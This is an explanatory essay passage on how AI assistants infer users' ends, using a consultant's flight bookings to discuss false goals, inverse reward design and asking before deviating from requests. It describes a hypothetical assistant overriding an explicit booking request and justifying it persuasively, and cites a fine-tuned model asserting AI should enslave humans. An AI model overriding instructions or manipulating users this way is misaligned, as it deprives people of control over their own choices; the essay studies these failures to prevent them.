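Suppose an assistant sees mostly work on a consultant's screen and wrongly concludes that the consultant wants a promotion above all. It records three wants that serve the promotion, three means to each want, and three kinds of choice that each means affects. The false end then influences 27 kinds of choice, including dinners, conferences and early meetings, whereas a false link at the bottom of the graph would influence only one.

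Other ends still count, so the false one will not decide every choice. Suppose the client invites the consultant to dinner tonight, and the consultant could still catch the late direct flight afterward. If the dinner has an 80% chance of helping with the promotion, and the promotion has a weight of *w*, dinner followed by the late flight scores 0.285 + 0.8*w*. This beats the one-stop flight's 0.87 only if *w* is above about 0.73, slightly more than the weight of family life.

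A smaller weight would still determine the outcome of closer decisions, such as whether to spend a free Saturday at a conference. Each decision might look reasonable by itself, and the consultant could accept several before noticing the pattern.

A false end can also be a real means mistaken for an end. If the ladder stopped at "home before bedtime", the assistant would keep rushing the consultant home even in weeks when the child was away.

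Marklund and colleagues show how a learned model can make the same mistake. When people compare examples of behaviour, they may give credit for what they expect to happen next. A standard learning method then mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. That mixture produces the worst-case result mentioned earlier, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that future systems will be able to separate ends from means perfectly. One could try to separate them by asking people for their reasons, but a hierarchy makes a sharp distinction between ends and means and can misclassify them.

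Errors can also spread through a learned model, along paths that are harder to trace. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) studied three openly documented training processes. Direct preference optimization shifted the models' brand recommendations by 11 to 24 percentage points, even though the training comparisons mentioned almost no brands. The models also switched from ketchup to pesto when asked to choose a sauce.

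Parikh suspects that the change came from the AI judges that ranked the answers, but has not established this. The new recommendations are not necessarily worse.

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a more alarming case, in which a language model fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to assert that AI should enslave humans. Developers can't remove this error by deleting a line, because no entry in the model corresponds to it. In a hierarchy, the consultant can correct all 27 kinds of choice at once by deleting "promotion", if they notice the error.

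The false end is most dangerous when the consultant has already said what they want. If they write "book me the one-stop flight", an assistant with no theory about their career would probably book it. An assistant convinced that they want a promotion might book the late flight instead, because it thinks dinner with the client would serve that goal. It would then have used its mistaken belief to dismiss the consultant's request, which was evidence against that belief.

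A learned model can also override a request, for example by giving 25 past direct flights more weight than tonight's message. But with a hierarchy, the assistant can give a persuasive excuse, such as "I chose this because your career matters to you." Someone who half believes their career should matter more may find this hard to reject.

OpenAI's rule that inferred preferences must not override explicit instructions would prevent the assistant from changing the flight without telling the user. But an assistant that always followed instructions literally would also sometimes fail to serve the user's true ends, as it would tonight if it followed the standing instruction to book direct flights.

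### Treating the objective as a guess

An assistant is less likely to override the consultant if it records how sure it is of each end. Ma and colleagues build on assistance games, a mathematical framework in which a machine tries to achieve goals that only the person it is helping knows. The machine learns about them from what the person says and does, and asks a question when the answer is likely to be worth the trouble. Ma and colleagues cite research in which language model agents made confident assumptions about the user's intent early in a conversation and failed to recover from them.

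In the consultant's graph, the assistant could record a 40% chance that the promotion is an end, separately from how much it would matter if it were one. The low probability is also a reason to ask the consultant, especially since the answer would affect 27 kinds of choice, so the assistant shouldn't just multiply the weight by 0.4 and keep booking.

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, applies the same idea to a stated objective. The machine treats the objective as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. If *w* is the true objective and *w̃* the stated one, the machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

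P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w̃* | *w*) × P(*w*)

P(*w̃* | *w*) is the chance that someone with the true objective *w* would have stated *w̃*. It is higher when following *w̃* in the familiar situations would have scored well under *w*.

Suppose the consultant could have said either "book direct flights" or "get me home before eight". On ordinary evenings, only the direct flight lands before eight, so both instructions lead to the same booking. Someone who likes direct flights and someone who cares about bedtime are then equally likely to say "book direct flights". If the assistant first considered the two motives equally likely, the instruction leaves the odds at 50–50. Tonight, when the two motives would lead to different bookings, the assistant should recognise that it doesn't know which motive the consultant has.

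The same instruction would be stronger evidence of the consultant's motive if the consultant had given it in a week when the direct flights were landing late. Someone who cared about bedtime would then have had little reason to ask for them. If such a person had a 12% chance of giving this instruction, and someone who liked direct flights had an 88% chance, the instruction would raise the probability that the consultant liked direct flights from 50% to 88%. The assistant would therefore need to record when the consultant gave the instruction and the flight timetable at the time.

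Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds. In one, the designer had written an objective without considering lava, and the agent avoided lava because it couldn't be sure what the designer would want. The method still needs a set of possible objectives to start from. If none of them includes the consultant's friends, the assistant won't consider that the friends might matter, however uncertain it is about which objective is right.

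### Asking before departing from a request

Suppose the assistant thinks that something other than the requested flight would serve the consultant better. If it is right, changing the booking gains 10 points, and if it is wrong, the change costs 20. A question costs one point of the consultant's patience, and we can assume for now that the consultant answers correctly. The average results, compared with simply following the request, are:

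| Chance that the assistant is right | Change the booking silently | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −5 | +4 |
| 80% | +4 | +7 |
| 98% | +9.4 | +8.8 |

Following the request scores zero, which is the best score in the top row. Asking is best when the chance is between 10% and 95%. At 80%, making a silent change scores higher than following the request but lower than asking.

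A rule based on this calculation alone would still let an overconfident assistant override people. An assistant that thinks it has a 98% chance of being right, when the true chance is 80%, would change the booking without asking and lose three points on average compared with asking. For purchases, the safer rule is to always ask before departing from an explicit request, even if some of the questions are unnecessary.

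The figures are invented, and a limited search found no study that measured how much harm an assistant prevents by asking before it overrides a request. Real people also give hurried or careless answers, so when the assistant asks, it should mention what the user would give up, as in "Do you want to stay for dinner and miss bedtime?"

### Checking the hierarchy against a learned model

Asking about every booking would tire the user, so the assistant needs a way to tell when its reasons may be wrong. It could build both a hierarchy and a learned model, then ask only when they disagree. Suppose each chooses between the same two flights and is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. They would disagree on 18% of trips. By asking about those, the assistant could reduce its errors from 10% to the 1% of trips where both are wrong.

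This would work tonight even though the learned model is wrong, because that model favours the direct flight and the hierarchy favours the one-stop flight. The disagreement doesn't show which is right, but it is enough to prompt a question.

In Wojtowicz and colleagues' study, people corrected the learned model, which is a related kind of check. In the three comparisons where the corrections helped, they raised accuracy on new choices by 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points. They helped most when the model had data on only a few choices, and the uncorrected models caught up as they got more. Stated reasons may therefore be most useful for a new user, or for someone like the consultant whose many choices are all alike.

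The 1% figure depends on the two models making different mistakes. If software built the hierarchy from the same bookings that trained the learned model, both could treat "direct" as the consultant's reason for choosing a flight and select the same wrong flight. Both could also omit friends if the consultant only used the assistant for work. The most useful evidence would come from outside that record, such as the consultant's explanation of why they rejected one of the assistant's suggestions.
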